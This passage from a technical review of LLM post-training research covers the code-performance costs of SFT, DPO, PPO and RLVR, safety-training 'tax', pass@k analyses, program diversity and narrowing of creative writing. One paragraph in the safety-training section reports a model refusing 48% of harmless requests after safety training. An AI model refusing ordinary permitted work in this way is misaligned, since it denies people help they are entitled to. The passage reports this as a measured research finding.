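| HumanEval (chat request) | – | 81.7 | 78.0 | 81.7 | – |
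| DS-1000 (data science requests) | – | 12.7 | 14.6 | 37.9 | – |

The same base model gained seven points on BigCodeBench when its developers post-trained it but lost 12 when the researchers did. On HumanEval Infilling, the developers' version lost nine points and the researchers' version lost one. Whether post-training lowers scores, and by how much, therefore depends on the data and the rest of the recipe. The researchers' run included no preference training, so RLHF can't have caused its losses.

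After about 3,750 examples, the model answered chat requests on HumanEval as well as it did at the end of training. Data science tasks required the second dataset, whose first fifth raised the DS-1000 score from 14.6 to 33.2. Scores also fluctuated between checkpoints. The SAFIM score went from 50.5 to 37.4 and back up to 48.2 at three consecutive checkpoints, so the size of the tax again depended on when training stopped.

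### Preference pairs from passing and failing programs

Sivapiran and Uddin (2026), in *Reward-Free Code Alignment from Pretrained or Fine-Tuned LLM*, applied preference training on code to the base and instruction-tuned versions of five models. Each model wrote several answers to the same programming instruction. The researchers ran the answers and paired those that passed, labeled as preferred, with those that failed, labeled as rejected. Each model learned from its own answers, so the gains can't have come from copying a stronger model.

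After SFT on the preferred answers, the researchers applied either DPO or BoNBoN. BoNBoN trains a model to answer as if it had written several replies and kept the best. It does this by combining imitating the best reply with comparing the best and the worst.

HumanEval+ and other tests measured correctness. For code quality, an LLM judge gave marks out of 10 for readability, style, efficiency, explanation and following instructions. Each cell below gives the scores before training, after DPO and after BoNBoN, in that order.

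| Model | HumanEval+, from base | HumanEval+, from tuned | Quality, from base | Quality, from tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 32.3 → 47.6 / 47.6 | 54.9 → 50.6 / 48.2 | 0.03 → 0.03 / 0.03 | 5.42 → 6.53 / 6.46 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 67.1 → 70.1 / 71.3 | 81.1 → 81.1 / 81.1 | 1.27 → 1.42 / 1.47 | 7.59 → 7.58 / 7.48 |
| CodeLlama 7B | 1.8 → 1.2 / 0.6 | 31.7 → 31.7 / 29.9 | 0.48 → 0.75 / 0.84 | 0.60 → 0.44 / 0.37 |
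| DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B | 28.0 → 29.9 / 31.7 | 62.8 → 62.8 / 59.8 | 0.19 → 0.18 / 0.24 | 3.35 → 3.32 / 3.33 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 7B | 39.6 → 37.8 / 35.4 | 64.0 → 65.9 / 64.0 | 1.15 → 1.36 / 1.47 | 6.19 → 6.20 / 6.22 |

Three of the five base models became more accurate, but only Llama improved by a wide margin. About two-thirds of its 15-point gain came from the SFT step, before DPO began. When DPO started from the tuned models, it lowered the average by half a point. Each HumanEval+ problem counts for 0.6 points, so most of the changes in the table reflect only a few problems. No base model matched its own tuned version on HumanEval+.

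Sivapiran and Uddin conclude that preference training improves code quality more reliably than correctness. The percentage gains behind this conclusion are large partly because the starting scores were very low. CodeLlama's 75% improvement is a rise from 0.48 to 0.84 out of 10. Among the tuned models, only Llama gained noticeably in quality, by about a point, and its correctness fell. They used separate preference data for quality and correctness, so this doesn't show that a single model traded one for the other.

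The judge was GPT-3.5, an old model. In a check on 200 problems, 85% of its scores came within three points of a human annotator's. Averaging over 500 problems would mostly cancel random errors of that size, but not a consistent bias toward a certain style.

### PPO and DPO on programming contests

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is the usual reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF, and OpenAI used it for InstructGPT. It limits how much each update can change the model. By 2024, direct preference optimisation (DPO) was leading on academic benchmarks, while well-known products such as ChatGPT relied on PPO. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) compared the two on programming contest problems using Meta's Code Llama models, which newer models have long since surpassed.

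Both methods used test cases as the training signal. PPO received a reward of 10 for a program that passed every test and 0 otherwise, while DPO trained on pairs of correct and incorrect programs. Because no human preferences were involved, this was RLVR rather than RLHF. The table shows results for the 34-billion-parameter model, with pass@5 for APPS and, for CodeContests, the share of problems solved when the model writes 1,000 programs and submits ten.

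| Training | APPS, introductory | APPS, interview | APPS, competition | CodeContests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 38.6 | 10.1 | 3.9 | 15.2 |
| DPO, fixed pairs | – | – | – | 0.0 |
| DPO, model's own answers | 34.2 | 9.3 | 3.7 | 3.2 |
| PPO | 44.4 | 18.0 | 9.1 | 22.4 |

The advantage of proximal policy optimization (PPO) over supervised fine-tuning (SFT) grew with model size. The 7-billion-parameter model did slightly worse after PPO than after SFT at every difficulty level of the APPS coding benchmark. After direct preference optimization (DPO) on a fixed set of preference pairs, the largest model wrote meaningless fragments.

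Xu and colleagues explain such failures with a small example. Suppose the starting model gives answers A and B an even chance and never gives answer C, and the only training pair prefers A to B. If a and b are the trained model's probabilities for A and B, the DPO loss is

log( 1 + (b/a)^β )

This reaches its minimum whenever b is 0. A model that answers A 10% of the time and C 90% of the time therefore scores as well under DPO as one that always answers A. The exact solution of the RLHF objective would keep the probability of C at zero. PPO comes closer to that solution because it penalizes moving away from the starting model on the answers the model gives, including those not in the pairs.

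PPO's success depended heavily on its settings. With a batch of 64 answers and no refinements, it scored 18.0 on the introductory problems, far below both SFT and DPO. Rescaling the reward signal within each batch raised the score to 38.1, larger batches raised it to 42.3, and gradually updating the reference model toward the trained one raised it to 44.4. Without these changes, the results would have favored DPO over PPO.

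*Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024) repeated the comparison with ordinary preference data, which is not based on test results. The starting model, Tülu 2 13B after SFT, averaged 45.1 on two coding tests. Across five preference datasets, the average was 43.5 after DPO and 46.4 after PPO. PPO still led by 2.9 points, but neither algorithm changed coding ability much.

The choice of preference data mattered more. Ivison and colleagues applied DPO with 14 different datasets, and coding scores ranged from 37.7 to 46.6. The lowest came from training on 2024 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where volunteers choose between two models' answers. That training lowered the coding score by 7.4 points and raised the instruction-following score by 6.5. This is unusually direct evidence that training on human preferences can make a model worse at code. Such training doesn't always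 have this effect, since Chatbot Arena votes from 2023 left the coding score at 45.9.

Later work suggests that DPO's main weakness is its fixed set of answers. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) reports that DPO with constantly refreshed answers performed about as well as GRPO, a newer algorithm that scores each answer against others to the same request. Both clearly beat DPO on fixed pairs. Xu and colleagues' contest results don't fit this well, because their DPO models did worse than SFT even when they learned from their own answers. Olmo 3's gains from DPO show that even fixed pairs can work for contest code when they are suitable.

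The same paper compares training on checkable tasks with training on tasks that have no automatic check. Training on only one kind barely improved performance on the other, or reduced it. Training on one kind and then the other brought large improvements, which gives some support to recipes that follow reinforcement learning on code with a stage of training on open-ended requests.

Using fixed data also avoids running new programs throughout training, which is slow and expensive. *Efficient Post-training of LLMs for Code Generation With Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) concludes that a model can learn effectively from stored programs whose test results are already known. *Performance, Efficiency and Collapse* (2026) suggests this may be because models are pretrained on a great deal of human code, so stored human programs may resemble what a model would have written itself.

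### What the reward pays for

When the reward depends only on passing tests, a slow program that passes gets the same reward as a fast one. In *RLPF*, Jing, Cui and colleagues (2026) examined the consequences by training the same model with different rewards. They used GRPO to train Qwen3-32B on 1,413 tasks in six programming languages and tested it on 306 tasks of other types. Each task came with a simple working program, which set the speed baseline, and a faster one written by an expert.

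Their full reward rises in steps. An answer with no usable code gets −0.05, code that doesn't compile gets 0, a program that crashes gets 0.05, and one that runs but gives wrong output gets 0.10. A correct program gets at least 0.15, or more if its speed earns it:

R = E + 0.16·F + 0.10·X, where E = (T_b − T_c)/(T_b − T_r), limited to between 0 and 1

T_b, T_r and T_c are the running times of the baseline, the expert's program and the new program. F is 1 if the new program is faster than the baseline, and X is 1 if it is at least as fast as the expert's. If the baseline takes ten seconds, the expert's program two and the new program four, the new program closes three-quarters of the gap and gets 0.75 + 0.16 = 0.91.

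| Reward used in training | Correct (%) | Faster than baseline (%) | At least as fast as expert (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 11.1 | 8.2 | 5.6 |
| Correctness only | 50.0 | 31.7 | 16.3 |
| Running time only | 37.9 | 31.7 | 17.6 |
| Full reward | 54.6 | 46.4 | 25.8 |

With correctness as the only reward, the model solved 153 tasks, but more than a third of those programs were no faster than the baseline. With the full reward, it solved 167, and only 15% of those programs were no faster. The 14 extra correct programs could be due to chance, especially with a single random seed, but the 45 extra programs that beat the baseline are much harder to explain that way. Rewarding running time alone produced fewer correct programs, probably because speed doesn't matter until a program works, and few did at first.

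Much of the rise from 11% to about 50% correct probably came from practice on one benchmark's kind of task. On EffiBench-X, a benchmark that the model had not trained for, the full reward hardly changed correctness. On the EffiBench-X problems that the model could solve both before and after training, its programs ran 3.9% faster on average.

Training on people's approval or on visible tests can raise a model's reward without making its programs correct more often. Pass@k helps answer a separate question, which is whether RLVR lets a model solve new problems or only lets it solve the same problems in fewer attempts.

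### Safety training on its own

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Tax*, measured how much accuracy a finished reasoning model loses when developers add safety training. They fine-tuned s1.1-32B, an open model, on 1,000 harmful questions with refusals. One dataset had the same short piece of reasoning before every refusal, while the other, a sample from the SafeChain collection, had long reasoning. The table shows average accuracy on three tests of mathematics and science, and the researchers did not test code.

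| Model | Accuracy (%) | Harmful answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.8 | 16.7 |
| After reasoning training | 63.4 | 60.4 |
| Then short refusals | 32.5 | 0.8 |
| Then refusals with long reasoning | 56.3 | 30.8 |

Training on short refusals removed nearly all harmful answers but lowered accuracy by 31 points, more than reasoning training had added. The model may have learned to use short reasoning for everything, in which case the style of the examples caused much of the drop. Training on 1,000 harmless questions with equally short reasoning would help separate the effect of short reasoning from the effect of refusals. Short reasoning isn't always harmful, since *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) cites an experiment in which shorter reasoning gave a better balance of safety and accuracy.

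SafeChain's developers had reported that their data could even improve reasoning on some benchmarks. Huang and colleagues found losses of varying size. On a 32-billion-parameter model from DeepSeek, the SafeChain data lowered the score on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, by only one point. A related DeepSeek model had written SafeChain's answers, and Huang and colleagues suspect that safety data harms reasoning less when it resembles the model's own writing. The data also improved safety less on this model, lowering the share of harmful answers only from 50.7% to 42.1%.

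*A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that safety training inevitably reduces some abilities, including code completion. Researchers have proposed many remedies, such as better safety data, altered algorithms and freezing the parameters that matter most for reasoning, but the survey finds that these still leave a slight loss.

In *SAVeR²*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured how several kinds of safety training affected the coding performance of small reasoning models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. STAR-1 uses supervised fine-tuning on safety examples, while the PPO and GRPO versions used a single reward for safe answers. Their own method, SAVeR², combines several safety rewards with continued training on mathematics, code and other reasoning problems.

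| Training | 7B: safe replies | 7B: LiveCodeBench | 7B: HumanEval | 14B: safe replies | 14B: LiveCodeBench | 14B: HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.1 | 39.8 | 89.6 | 76.7 | 50.0 | 88.4 |
| STAR-1 | 99.0 | 36.1 | 83.5 | 99.7 | 45.8 | 79.9 |
| PPO | 98.4 | 31.3 | 84.8 | 97.4 | 45.2 | 93.9 |
| GRPO | 92.0 | 34.9 | 84.8 | 95.0 | 49.4 | 89.0 |
| SAVeR² | 99.0 | 33.7 | 90.2 | 100.0 | 51.2 | 90.2 |

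"Safe replies" is the percentage of responses to direct harmful requests that were safe. All four methods lowered the 7B model's LiveCodeBench score, by between 4 and 8 points. The scores are consistent with a test set of 166 problems, so any one of these losses could be chance, but four losses together are more persuasive. The 14B model fared better, so a loss is not inevitable. GRPO made the 14B model much safer and left both coding scores almost unchanged, although its reward was based only on safety.

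SAVeR² also changes the safety updates. If g_s is the direction that training on safety would move the parameters and g_r the direction for reasoning, the method replaces g_s with

g_s − [ min(0, g_s·g_r) / ‖g_r‖² ]·g_r

When the two directions conflict, their product g_s·g_r is negative, and the formula removes the part of the safety update that works against reasoning; otherwise it leaves the update unchanged. The guarantee holds only for very small steps and for the reasoning problems used in training. The 7B model still lost six points on LiveCodeBench, although the paper describes the method as effectively eliminating the safety tax.

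Tests with parts of the method removed suggest that continued practice on reasoning improved coding more than the formula did. The 7B model scored 33.7 on LiveCodeBench with both, 32.5 without the formula, and 30.1 without the practice. These gaps amount to only two to six problems, but they are consistent with the developers' experience that a model keeps skills better if it continues to practice them.

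Safety training can also make a model refuse harmless requests, which coding benchmarks such as LiveCodeBench don't measure. The 7B SAVeR² model refused 48% of harmless requests on three tests of excessive caution, up from 5% before safety training. Adding harmless requests to the training data cut this to 22%. Such refusals could affect programmers, for example when they ask how to kill a frozen process.

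## Experiments that draw many answers to each coding problem

After RLVR, a model usually solves more coding problems on a single try. It may have learned to solve problems it couldn't solve before, or it may now solve reliably what it used to solve once in ten tries. Both changes raise the score for single answers. To tell them apart, researchers sample tens or hundreds of answers to each problem from the model before and after training, and count the problems that each version solves at least once.

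### How pass@k works

The standard way to estimate pass@k comes from Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, the paper that introduced HumanEval. Drawing exactly k answers and checking whether any of them passes gives a noisy result. They instead drew a larger number n for each problem (200 in their tests), counted the number c that passed, and computed

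pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n, and C(n−c, k) is the number of ways to choose k from the n−c answers that failed. The fraction is therefore the chance that k answers picked at random from the sample are all wrong. The benchmark score is the average over all problems.

If three of ten answers pass and k is 5, the fraction is 21/252 and pass@5 is 91.7%. The formula above is unbiased, but treating 3/10 as the model's true success rate gives estimates that are too low on average. In this example, it gives 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83.2%.

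Suppose two models attempt the same ten problems. Model A has a 30% chance of solving each problem on any try. Model B has a 90% chance on each of six problems and never solves the other four.

| Answers per problem (k) | Model A, pass@k (%) | Model B, pass@k (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 54 |
| 2 | 51 | 59 |
| 3 | 66 | 60 |
| 10 | 97 | 60 |

B clearly outperforms A with one answer per problem, but A does better with three and solves almost every problem with ten. If B were A after RLVR, the training would have made the model reliable on six problems and unable to solve four others.

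The best sampling temperature also depends on k. Chen and colleagues found that the best temperature for one of their models was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100.

### More reliable on fewer problems

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in real models. Their main coding test used a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model that other developers had trained with RLVR on 12,000 programming problems. The starting model had already been instruction-tuned, so comparing the two models measures the effect of RLVR alone.

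On 880 LiveCodeBench problems, RLVR raised pass@1 from 23.8% to 28.1%. But with 128 answers per problem, the starting model solved about 50% of the problems and the RLVR model only 42.8%. The starting model's solve rate was still rising steeply at 128 answers. The researchers report similar trends on HumanEval+ and MBPP+. On mathematics, the starting models caught up after tens or hundreds of answers.

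The two versions solved mostly the same problems. In a stretch of about 50 LiveCodeBench problems that the paper lists individually, the starting model solved 23 and the RLVR model solved 20. Both solved 19 of these, so the RLVR model missed four that the starting model had solved and added only one.

Longer training widened the gap in a mathematics experiment. The table shows the results of training another 7-billion-parameter model with GRPO.

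| GRPO steps | Training problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

Most of the single-try gain on new problems came in the first 150 steps, and most of the loss at 256 tries came later.

The way GRPO assigns credit helps explain why RLVR adds few new problems. Within each group of answers to the same problem, it gives answer i the advantage

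Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

and makes answers with a positive advantage more likely. If every answer in the group fails, all the rewards are 0, every advantage is 0, and the model learns nothing from that problem. With 16 answers per group, a problem that the model solves 1% of the time yields no success about 85% of the time. The problems that the model most needs to learn therefore contribute least. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) offers an explanation for the losses: where correct answers are rare, RLVR tends to strengthen the model's most confident answer even if it is wrong.

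The sampling settings may have favored the starting model. Yue and colleagues used a temperature of 0.6 for both versions, and a higher temperature might have helped the RLVR model at large k, though they found that temperature had little effect on its performance. Anthropic's RLHF code model beat its base model at every k when each used its best settings, but it was trained on human preferences rather than test results.

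### Lucky guesses and weak tests

Some researchers object that a large k gives a model many chances to succeed by luck. In mathematics, for example, it can reach the right number through faulty reasoning. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, therefore counted a correct answer only if an LLM judge also accepted the reasoning. By this measure, a 32-billion-parameter model trained with RLVR scored higher than its base model on two years of the AIME contest at every k up to 1,024. The advantage was less apparent on two easier benchmarks, and RLVR did not improve results on a third, which included many physics problems.

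Yue and colleagues had checked by hand for lucky guesses. Among the hardest grade-school math problems each model solved, the base model had at least one solution with sound reasoning for 24 of 25, and the RLVR model for 23 of 25. Luck therefore explains little of either model's success on those problems, but it may matter more on AIME, where they checked only a handful of questions.

For code, they argued that a program is unlikely to pass every test by guesswork. *A Survey on Large Language Models for Code Generation* (2024) points out that this depends on the tests, and HumanEval averages only 7.7 tests per problem. If each wrong program has a 1% chance of passing weak tests, there is a 72% chance that at least one of 128 wrong programs will pass. A model that makes more varied mistakes has more ways to pass with a wrong program, so weak tests could inflate the starting model's score at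 large k. The larger test suites of HumanEval+ and MBPP+ reduce this risk. Running both models' successful programs on new, stricter tests would measure how much inflation remains.

Coding also provides a counterexample. Wen and colleagues cite results for AceReason-Nemotron, a family of models trained with RLVR on mathematics and code, that show a lasting pass@k advantage on a recent version of LiveCodeBench. The *AceReason-Nemotron* (2025) paper reports single-try scores on that version of 44.1% for the 7-billion-parameter model and 54.9% for the 14-billion-parameter model. Wen and colleagues suggest that a base model is less likely to reach correct answers by guessing when problems are new and difficult.

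### Longer training and problems solved only afterward

In a 2025 paper on ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning), NVIDIA researchers argued that earlier training runs may have been too short and too narrow for models to discover anything new. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model for much longer on a range of tasks. They also kept a penalty for moving away from a reference model, which they periodically replaced with a newer version of the model in training. They reported that the trained model learned to solve puzzles on which the starting model did poorly.

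Four of the ProRL researchers later helped test this claim more strictly in *The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025). The study compared the models question by question, drawing more than a thousand answers to most questions and up to 16,384 to some puzzles. On 3,404 questions in mathematics, science, logic, factual knowledge and code, the second ProRL model solved 48 that its starting model never solved, but failed on 175 that the starting model had solved.

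Bad luck in sampling can make either model miss a question, but it should produce similar numbers of gains and losses. The imbalance between 48 and 175 is far too large to be chance under McNemar's test. The 7-billion-parameter AceReason-Nemotron model gained 28 questions and lost 56, so its lead on LiveCodeBench didn't extend to the whole collection. A 14-billion-parameter model from another family gained 16 and lost 23, a difference that chance could explain. These totals combine code with other subjects.

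The gains in reliability were often large. On a hard graph-coloring puzzle, the first ProRL model succeeded on 96% of single tries, compared with 12% for its starting model, although both solved every question within 2,048 tries. On three other kinds of puzzle, the ProRL model still led at the largest number of tries tested, which supports the original claim for those tasks.

In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) give clearer evidence that reinforcement learning can teach a model something new. They turned a 2010 browser game about sorting robots into programming puzzles with an invented syntax that no model could have seen in pretraining. A Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters solved none of the test puzzles in 128 tries at each. Ordinary GRPO didn't help because no answer received a reward.

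The researchers then gave partial credit for the fraction of tests passed. This raised the reward but produced almost no complete solutions, and progress stalled after about 100 steps. From that checkpoint, they switched back to rewarding only complete solutions. The model solved less than 1% of the puzzles for about another 450 steps, and then its success rate jumped to nearly 100%. It eventually solved all 100 test puzzles.

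The test puzzles belonged to the same narrow family as the 742 used in training, so the model had learned one kind of puzzle rather than a general skill. In separate tests on programs that simulate bouncing balls, trained models coped with harder cases and new combinations of familiar features but did badly when a problem needed an unconventional solution. Even so, the puzzle result shows that a model that fails a problem in 128 tries may still learn to solve it. Code suits this training approach because test cases make partial credit easy to give.

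*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examines 29 grade-school math problems that a small model got wrong before RLVR and right afterward. When allowed 64 tries per problem, the starting model solved all 29. Short training mostly taught the model to format its work, while longer training also modestly improved its reasoning.

Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, gave models outside help with problems they could rarely or never solve. In each of three rounds, they sampled 256 answers per problem to find the limit of a model's ability, applied SFT on a teacher model's solutions to 20 problems near that limit, and then ran GRPO. Averaged over five starting models, pass@256 rose by 9.8 points, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5 points. Part of the gain came from the teacher, since Yue and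 colleagues had already found that a model trained on a stronger model's solutions outscored its base model at every k.

A language model gives every possible program some tiny probability, so whether a solution is "new" is a matter of degree in all these experiments. In practice, what matters is whether the model produces a correct program within a feasible number of tries. On present evidence, ordinary RLVR mostly reduces the number of tries needed, and it lets a model solve problems it previously couldn't within that limit when training gives partial credit or includes solutions from another source.

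### Variety among programs that run

Pass@k counts a problem as solved whether the model found one solution or fifty. *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (Shypula, Li and colleagues, 2025) measured variety more directly, but only among working programs. The researchers took 108 programming-contest problems and removed the goal from each, leaving a description of the input and a request for any function that processes it. Each model wrote 32 programs per task.

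A program counted as valid if it ran without errors and returned an output for every test input. Two valid programs counted as the same if they gave identical outputs on all the inputs, even if their code differed. One of the paper's scores is the number of different valid programs divided by 32.

Suppose a base model writes 8 valid programs, 7 of them different, and a tuned model writes 28, 16 of them different. With these invented figures, the base model would score 22% and the tuned model 50%, even though the tuned model repeats itself far more often.

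The results followed this pattern. Measures that ignored validity mostly showed less variety in models trained with preferences or reinforcement learning. When the researchers counted only valid, distinct behavior, these models produced more of it than both base models and SFT models. Their valid programs included more duplicates than the SFT models' did, but they wrote so many more valid programs that they still had more distinct ones. This explanation fits Karouzos and colleagues' finding that much of the variety lost on coding tests came from removing errors.

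DPO's advantage over SFT was small enough to be due to chance, while the reinforcement learning models' advantage was large and consistent. Most of those models had already been trained with DPO, however, and they didn't differ significantly from their DPO versions, so the gain can't be attributed to reinforcement learning alone.

The study's definition of "valid" is also loose, since a function that returns 7 for every input would qualify. The study is a good guide for someone who wants many different working programs, for instance as training data, but it is less useful for judging whether a model can find several correct solutions to a problem with a fixed goal.

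Preference-tuned models also did better in a similar test on 100 story prompts, but in that test an LLM judge scored both quality and similarity. The formula multiplies the quality scores of the two stories in each pair. If the judge gave both stories 0.9 instead of 0.5, the variety score would more than triple, even if the stories were no more different from each other. The result for stories therefore depends heavily on how the judge scores quality.

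### Training for useful variety

Bahlous-Boldi, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Vector Policy Optimization*, tried to prevent the narrowing during training. Their method, VPO, keeps a separate reward for each test case instead of combining them into one number. The model writes three programs in a row, so it can see its earlier attempts, and the whole set S receives the reward

R(S) = E_w[ max over y in S of w·r(x,y) ]

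Here r(x,y) is the list of rewards for program y, and w is a random set of weights that add up to 1. For each set of weights, only the best program counts.

Suppose there are two tests. A set of three programs that all pass only the first test earns 0.5 on average. If one of them instead passes only the second test, the set's average rises to 0.75, because one program always passes the test with more weight. An ordinary reward for the fraction of tests passed would give each of these programs 0.5, so it would not encourage variety. A program that passes both tests earns 1 under any weights, so the method still rewards complete solutions.

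The researchers trained two versions of a Qwen2.5-Coder model with 7 billion parameters, one with VPO and one with GRPO, using the same problems and matched compute. On 279 LiveCodeBench problems, the GRPO model did better with a single answer per problem, but the VPO model overtook it as the number of answers grew. The researchers then took 32 hard problems that neither model had solved in 30 tries and ran OpenEvolve, a program that repeatedly has a model build on its earlier attempts. Over 200 rounds, the VPO model kept finding new solutions after the GRPO model had stalled, including some to problems that the GRPO model never solved.

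VPO doesn't necessarily preserve everything the starting model could do. In a maze task, the GRPO model scored 0.432 with either three tries or 30, a sign that its answers were nearly identical. The VPO model improved from 0.512 with three tries to 0.593 with 30. But the starting model, which scored only 0.341 with three tries, reached 0.714 with 30 and beat every trained version. VPO also helps little when the same answer scores best on all the separate rewards, as was nearly the case in a test with five measures of chat quality.

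### One answer or many with a checker

A programmer who asks a chatbot for a function, or accepts a suggestion in an editor, usually sees one answer. Pass@1 is the relevant score for that use, so RLVR's gains on it help the programmer even if the model has learned nothing new.

Pass@k matters when software can generate many programs and test them automatically, as in a search for a faster algorithm or a fix for a bug that a test reproduces. One of Chen and colleagues' early models solved 37.7% of HumanEval with a single answer per problem. When they drew 100 answers and used the real tests to choose among them, it solved 77.5%. When they instead chose the answer to which the model gave the highest average probability, it solved only 44.5%. Without a good test suite, users therefore lose most of the advantage of a varied model.

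In Yue and colleagues' LiveCodeBench test, the starting model needed 128 programs per problem to reach its lead of about seven points. Generating that many may be worthwhile for a valuable problem that a computer can work on overnight, but not when someone is waiting for an answer.

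## Training experiments on creative writing

Developers can't run tests on a story the way they can on a program, so they mostly reward good writing based on which answers people choose. Those choices may be one reason models' stories are so alike.

### How a taste for the familiar narrows writing

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that people who compare answers favor text that feels familiar. Psychologists have found that people tend to like what they have met before and to trust text that is easy to process. If raters share these tendencies, the reward that a model learns from their choices is

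r(x,y) = q(x,y) + α·log π_ref(y|x)

Here q is the true quality of answer y, and α is the weight raters give familiarity. The base model's probability, π_ref(y|x), is a proxy for familiarity, because a model trained on a vast amount of text gives conventional wording high probability.

The exact solution of the RLHF objective multiplies each answer's starting probability by exp(r/β), where β sets the penalty for moving away from the starting model. With the biased reward, this becomes

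π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp( (α/β)·log π_ref(y|x) ) · exp( q(x,y)/β )

The middle factor is π_ref(y|x) raised to the power α/β, so

π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x)^(1+α/β) · exp( q(x,y)/β )

With no bias, the exponent is 1 and equally good answers keep their original proportions. Any positive α makes the common answers more common and the rare ones rarer.

Suppose a base model chooses among three story openings that readers consider equally good, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If α equals β, the exponent is 2, and the squared probabilities are 0.25, 0.09 and 0.04. Dividing each by their sum, 0.38, gives about 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11. With an exponent of 5, the first opening would appear in 92% of the stories.

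A more accurate reward model wouldn't help, because it would also learn the raters' bias more accurately. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) points out that more data of the same kind wouldn't help either. A weaker penalty for moving away from the starting model (a smaller β) would make the narrowing worse, because it increases α/β.

To look for the bias, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of answers with equal correctness ratings and compared the helpfulness ratings with the probabilities that two large base models gave the answers. Raters tended to prefer the more probable answer, with α at 0.57 for one base model and 0.65 for the other. But the more familiar of two equally correct answers may also be clearer, in which case raters are right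 to prefer it. The researchers also measured probability per token, while the formula uses the probability of the whole answer, so their estimates support the direction of the effect but can't be used directly in the formula's exponent.

Much of the narrowing happens before preference training begins. Zhang and colleagues had the 70-billion-parameter Tülu 3 models continue poems, and scored variety from 0 to 100% by how much the continuations differed in meaning. The base model scored 45.4%, the SFT model 20.8% and the DPO model 10.8%. SFT caused about 70% of the loss, and it also caused most of the narrowing in Olmo 3's stories. But SFT doesn't always narrow a model. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* reports that whether SFT reduces or increases variety depends on the model and the dataset, and that a model can even end up more varied than the texts it learned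 from.

*Is the Judge Its Twin?* (Nik Khah and Bahreini, 2026) tests the theory more directly. The study had models from each training stage of two 7-billion-parameter families, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, write very short stories, then measured each token's surprisal (how improbable it was) under an unrelated base model. Surprisal fell at SFT, by 9% for OLMo-2 and 25% for Zephyr, then rose very slightly at DPO, where it should have fallen if DPO pushes models toward generally familiar text. Under each family's own finished model, however, the DPO stories had lower surprisal than the SFT stories. DPO seems to have moved these models toward a house style more than toward conventional prose. The study used only ten prompts, so it is modest evidence against the simplest form of the theory.

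### Asking for several stories with their probabilities

Zhang and colleagues' remedy requires no training. Their prompt asks for five responses, each with a numerical probability, and can tell the model to choose only responses with a probability below 0.10. They reason that asking for one story produces the most typical one, while asking for a distribution of stories produces something closer to the range the model learned in pretraining.

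Given an ordinary request for a story beginning "Without a goodbye," the example model opened three stories in a row with the disappearance of a woman named Elara. With the new prompt, it wrote about an email from a friend, the death of the last star and a DJ who collapses mid-song. Across poems, stories and jokes, the method raised measured variety by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1. For each kind of writing, 30 people also rated how different pairs of texts were, from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar).

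| Text | One at a time | List of five | Five with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

For jokes, nearly all of the gain came from asking for a list, and adding the probabilities helped little. For stories, asking for a list alone made almost no difference, but adding the probabilities did. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) reports that the method does about as well as, or worse than, a plain request for all the answers. On simple questions with many right answers, GPT-4o eventually produced 94.1% of them with the plain request and 92.2% with the method. Those questions resemble the joke task more than the story task, so the two results may not conflict.

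The list prompt and the basic version of the new prompt increased variety but lowered quality, as judged by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, though the drop was smaller for larger models. Versions that had the model reason first, or spread the request over several turns, avoided the drop in larger models and sometimes improved quality.

The Tülu 3 result is the most informative about the effect of training. After DPO, the model kept 24% of the base model's variety in poems when asked for one poem at a time, and 67% with the new prompt. Much of the variety that training seems to destroy is therefore still in the model, and training has mainly changed what the model writes by default.

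### Elias in the lighthouse

*Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) lists four kinds of "slop": sensory clichés, intensifiers, formulaic constructions and repeated character names. In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) tried to find the source of this kind of repetition. They gave four models, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Allen Institute for AI, five simply worded requests for a story, 1,000 times each. Of the 20,000 stories, 88.3% contained at least one of the same 11 words. The table compares how often four of these words appear, per million words, in the models' stories, in 2,700 recent novels and in the stories in Olmo 3's post-training data.

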